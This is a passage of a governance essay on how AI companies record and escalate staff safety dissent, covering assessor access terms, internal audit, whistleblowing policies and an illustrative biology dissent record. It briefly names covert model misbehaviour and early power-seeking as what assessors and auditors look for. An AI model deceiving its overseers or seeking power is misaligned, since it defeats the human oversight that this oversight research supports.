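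Transluce has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI uses after training. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include information on how OpenAI uses the test results in release decisions. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

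Apollo's terms are the most informative about staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors can speak to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

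Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer speaking casually may be mistaken. But it suits facts better than dissent, because Apollo might verify a claim about a training run by reading the records but could hardly verify an employee's opinion without relying on the employee.

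OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. These terms are better than those of June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transluce has less freedom, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

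| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Chemical and biological weapons | Covert misbehaviour by models |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share as with a colleague on alignment risk | None specified | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others approach |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic must approve | Staff statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
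| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Subject to Anthropic's approval | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |

### The promise of employee-like access

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can usually approach any colleague and read much of the internal discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations assessing OpenAI could use its internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She values interviews because staff can point out what outside researchers are missing.

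Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. His former colleague Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking why this was necessary after Altman's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the members of the assessment teams. It adds that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

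OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, and access to unreleased models could be more useful than access to Slack for testing whether the models behave deceptively. But it does not answer the objection about staff, because an assessor with excellent access to a model can still miss a disagreement among the people who evaluated it.

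The critics are right that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to employee-like access, although Anthropic also chooses its assessors and keeps some information from them.

### Whether the three could use these routes

At Anthropic, the three biologists could walk over to METR's researchers and explain why they disagree with the nine. The company would not necessarily know, though a message on its internal systems might leave a record. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but the announced terms do not appear to guarantee them. The biologists would also have to judge how much laboratory detail to share, since a colleague working on alignment risk might not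 normally receive it.

METR could then report that three of twelve specialists thought the model had crossed the threshold. This number would not reveal customer data or model architecture, so Anthropic would have little obvious basis for removing it, although colleagues could probably guess who the three were. METR would find it harder to judge whether the three were right, because it acknowledged in its review of the February report that it lacked expertise in biological weapons. SecureBio has that expertise, but Anthropic could prevent it from publishing the disagreement.

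At OpenAI, none of the four assessments covers what a novice could do in biology with a model's help. If the three approached Apollo anyway and were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing their concerns. They might hesitate to take that step after the firings of Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

If OpenAI allowed the conversation, Apollo could look for documents recording the vote or ask the company to attest that three specialists had disagreed. If no such documents existed and OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report only the refusal.

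## Proposals for recording and escalating dissent

Outside assessors may not be able to report a disagreement that the developer never wrote down. Researchers, campaigners and AI company staff have published several proposals for handling staff concerns better, but these mostly cover who should hear a concern and how to protect the person who raises it.

### An auditor who reports to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that AI developers should have internal auditors, as listed companies commonly do. Internal auditors check whether a company's methods for managing risk work. They are part of the company but independent of senior management, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett argues that part-time directors rely on executives for information, and that executives may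 tell directors what they want to hear. Under his proposal, an executive responsible for risk would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that assessment.

The proposal draws on the Three Lines Model, a standard way of dividing risk management that Schuett had already applied to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The model separates the people who build and release a product, the specialists who advise and challenge them on risk, and the auditors who check both groups. The builders remain responsible for the risks they create.

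All twelve biologists would belong to the group that challenges the builders. Three of them disagree with colleagues in that group. The group would normally give executives a single conclusion, so an auditor would have to examine the discussion behind it to find the disagreement.

Schuett suggests that internal auditors could oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, and that they could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer goes to the auditors, they report the case to the board, and the directors take it up with management. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

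An auditor probably couldn't tell the board whether the three are right about the threshold. But she could report findings that a director could act on without knowing any biology, for example that nobody had tested repeated questions, or that the chief executive had not heard that a quarter of the specialists disagreed.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditors can examine a model, the technical systems around it, or the company's governance, which includes escalation routes and the power to override safety advice. A governance audit would be the natural way to check how a company handles dissent. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, and expect the findings to stay valid longest because decision-making structures change slowly.

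Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would go by between annual audits and would need a quicker, ad hoc review. The auditors would also need to interview staff, because policy documents and organisation charts would not reveal disagreement among them. Few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, which is one reason to prefer a mixed team, with a permanent head of audit inside the company and outside specialists for particular reviews.

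When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. Microsoft's framework now provides for independent internal audit. Under the White House accord, a board committee would receive reports from both an outside assessor and an internal team that oversees safety controls, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The internal team would resemble Schuett's auditors only if it were independent of the chief executive, which is not one of the accord's four commitments.

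### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

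1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism of it over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
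4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

These principles cover dissent. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future, so a concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. Saunders also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The nine-to-three vote would be confidential but not a trade secret, so under the fourth principle the three dissenters could publish it if other routes failed.

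The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but they did not explain how to tell when it has failed. If the three sent the board a memorandum and heard nothing for two months, they might conclude that the process had failed, while the company might insist that the directors were still considering the memorandum. A deadline for a written answer would resolve that disagreement, but the signatories did not ask for one.

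Companies and lawmakers have since adopted some of the letter's proposals. Anthropic has limited its use of non-disparagement agreements, and California law protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General. Staff still mostly lack the independent organisation the letter proposed. METR's researchers inside Anthropic come close to filling that role, but OpenAI's policy does not include independent safety researchers among the outside authorities staff can report to.

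### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Outsiders cannot judge whether a process is adequate if the company keeps it secret. On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. WIN, a whistleblowing network that supports the campaign, noted that OpenAI was then the only frontier company that had published its policy (WIN, 2025).

AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including whom it protects, how investigations work, how long they take and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the outcomes of reports, the proportion of anonymous reports and how many people left the company after reporting. AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1.

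Anthropic published one of its policies that December. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, it had found no public policy at Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral, and Meta's general whistleblower policy was not publicly available.

AIWI argues that publishing a policy does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because the policy describes procedures and legal protections rather than technology. It also cites a 2024 study that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases. At least one AI company objected to AIWI's campaigning and, AIWI told Transformer, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

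If their employer reached Level 1, the three could find out whether its channel accepts scientific disagreements before they needed to use it. Level 2 would help them decide whether using it was worthwhile, especially if the company counted safety concerns separately, since a total that combines dissent with fraud and harassment would be of little use.

### How the ratings treat staff concerns

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most detailed public scores for AI companies' whistleblowing policies. For the July edition, the institute rated nine companies on 29 criteria, scoring each out of 10. Microsoft and Amazon were not included. The table shows the scores of the four highest-rated companies.

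| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation process | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Quality checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Anthropic's scores rose from 9 to 10 on AI safety and from 1 to 3 on investigations after it published its policy. xAI scored 1.0 overall. No company scored any points for measuring how well its system works, and only Google scored any for letting people appeal.

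None of the 29 criteria covers whether a company records disagreement with a determination, tells the decision maker how many specialists disagreed, or publishes the split. The closest criterion covers reports of poor risk management, including pressure to deploy a model despite worrying levels of risk. All four companies in the table scored 10 on it, and a company can get full marks even if its chief executive never hears about the three reviewers.

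There are also reasons to be cautious about some of the scores. OpenAI received 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, but that timetable appears in its procedure for misconduct, not safety concerns. It received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line appears to provide this. Google scored 9 for ensuring that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Four months later, Andreas Kirsch published a clause from his Google contract that he said made no exception for such whistleblowing. Google has not published a policy, so much of its score rests on its answers to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

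A separate panel of experts graded each company's governance more broadly. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel also graded safety frameworks, using criteria from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates them. SaferAI's criteria for risk governance include clear responsibility for each risk, independent oversight and a safety-oriented culture. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, a B-, but that grade also covers how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, so it is weak evidence of how the company handles staff concerns.

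The institute recommends removing OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would help the three if the group sided with them and the chief executive wanted to launch anyway. If the group sided with the nine, the change would not help the three, and it would make it harder for a chief executive who agreed with them to step in.

### An illustrative dissent record

The following record and procedure are illustrative, and the figures are invented. Before discussing the results, each of the twelve specialists would privately write down whether they thought the model had crossed the threshold. Since everyone would have to answer, nobody would need to volunteer as a dissenter. Those in the minority could then file a record like this one before the company made its determination.

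| Part of the record | What the three would write |
|---|---|
| Conclusion they dispute | The model falls short of the biology threshold (nine agree, three disagree) |
| Their claim | A novice who keeps asking can get meaningful help making a known pathogen |
| Evidence | The model's first answer to laboratory problems was right 60% of the time, and its mistakes varied between attempts |
| Untested assumption | Novices will not notice a wrong answer and ask again |
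| Prediction | At least 40% of novices allowed three attempts per step will complete a harmless substitute procedure |
| What would change their minds | Fewer than 10% complete it |
| Request | Run this study, or apply the stronger safeguards until someone does |
| Restricted annex | Laboratory details, for readers with permission to see them |

Suppose the procedure has ten steps, and a novice needs a correct answer at each one. If the model's first answer is correct 60% of the time and she relies on it at every step, her chance of finishing is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). If she can ask three times at each step, her chance of getting at least one correct answer per step is 93.6% (1 − 0.4³), and her chance of finishing rises to about 52% (0.936¹⁰). This assumes that she can recognise a correct answer and that the model's mistakes are independent. The nine might reject both assumptions, but the chief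 executive could at least see from the record what the disagreement was about.

The three would send the record to the chief executive, the board's safety committee and the head of internal audit at the same time, so no manager could withhold it. The chief executive would have to answer in writing within ten days, and before any public release. The answer would have to identify which claim the company rejected and why, but the chief executive could still release the model. If an emergency required a faster decision, the chief executive would tell the committee the same day and answer by the original deadline. The auditor would check that the answer arrived and addressed the argument.

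The system card would then include a summary such as this:

> Twelve specialists reviewed the biology results. Nine concluded that the model falls below our threshold. Three disagreed, because they expect persistent novices to recover from its mistakes. We accepted the majority's view because we think novices would rarely recognise a wrong answer. We have not tested this directly, and will publish the results of a study by 1 March.

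Others have already proposed parts of this procedure. The "Right to Warn" signatories called for staff to have a route to the board, and Schuett argued for involving auditors. Written dissent from a draft decision has a precedent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Neither the signatories nor AIWI asked companies to publish how many specialists disagreed, although Anthropic published that number for its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic already sends internal feedback to the chief executive before the decision, so to adopt the procedure it would mainly need to add a count of dissenters, a duty to answer them and a public summary.

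### Objections

Schuett accepts that auditors would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months if it had found flaws and the company had repeated its assessment. He replies that rushing is also expensive, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. But those mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, so the example is weak support for a safety dissent procedure. A better reply is that a deadline limits the delay. Ten days is about 9% of the 110 days between major releases, and the company could prepare the launch during that time. The study would take longer, but the chief executive could refuse it.

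A company's lawyers might worry more that the record would become evidence after an accident. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Most of the reports also presumably concerned ordinary misconduct, not scientific disagreement. Avoiding a written record would not fully protect the company anyway, because the three could still testify about what they had told their colleagues. A reasoned answer would show that the company had considered the warning, which would look better than leaving the memorandum unanswered.

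Leaks would be especially dangerous in biology. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, letting them read sensitive material only in a secure environment, and limiting how long they can use it. The restricted annex similarly lets a director understand the dispute without reading laboratory instructions. Better internal channels might also reduce leaks. AIWI reviewed whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and found that most people had raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside after that failed. However, known cases leave out most concerns that employers resolved, so the review can't show how many leaks a good channel prevents.

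Staff may also be less candid if they know that someone is keeping a record. One insider told AIWI in an anonymous survey that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Collecting everyone's view in private would help, but executives could still identify the three from their signatures on the dissent. A company could let them omit their names, although the chief executive might then be unable to ask them questions. It could also survey staff regularly to see whether the problem is getting worse. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

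The hardest objection to answer is that dissent could become a formality. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an audit function through informal influence, and that a company may benefit from looking well audited whatever the audits achieve. A chief executive could answer every dissent with the same polite paragraph. The auditor could object if an answer ignored the argument, but not if it addressed the argument and still reached the wrong conclusion. If a company answered 20 dissents over two years and never ordered a test, added a safeguard or changed a determination, staff might reasonably suspect that nobody was taking them seriously. But a company with excellent evaluators could have the same record. The written predictions would help distinguish the two cases, because the auditor could count how often the dissenters had turned out to be right.
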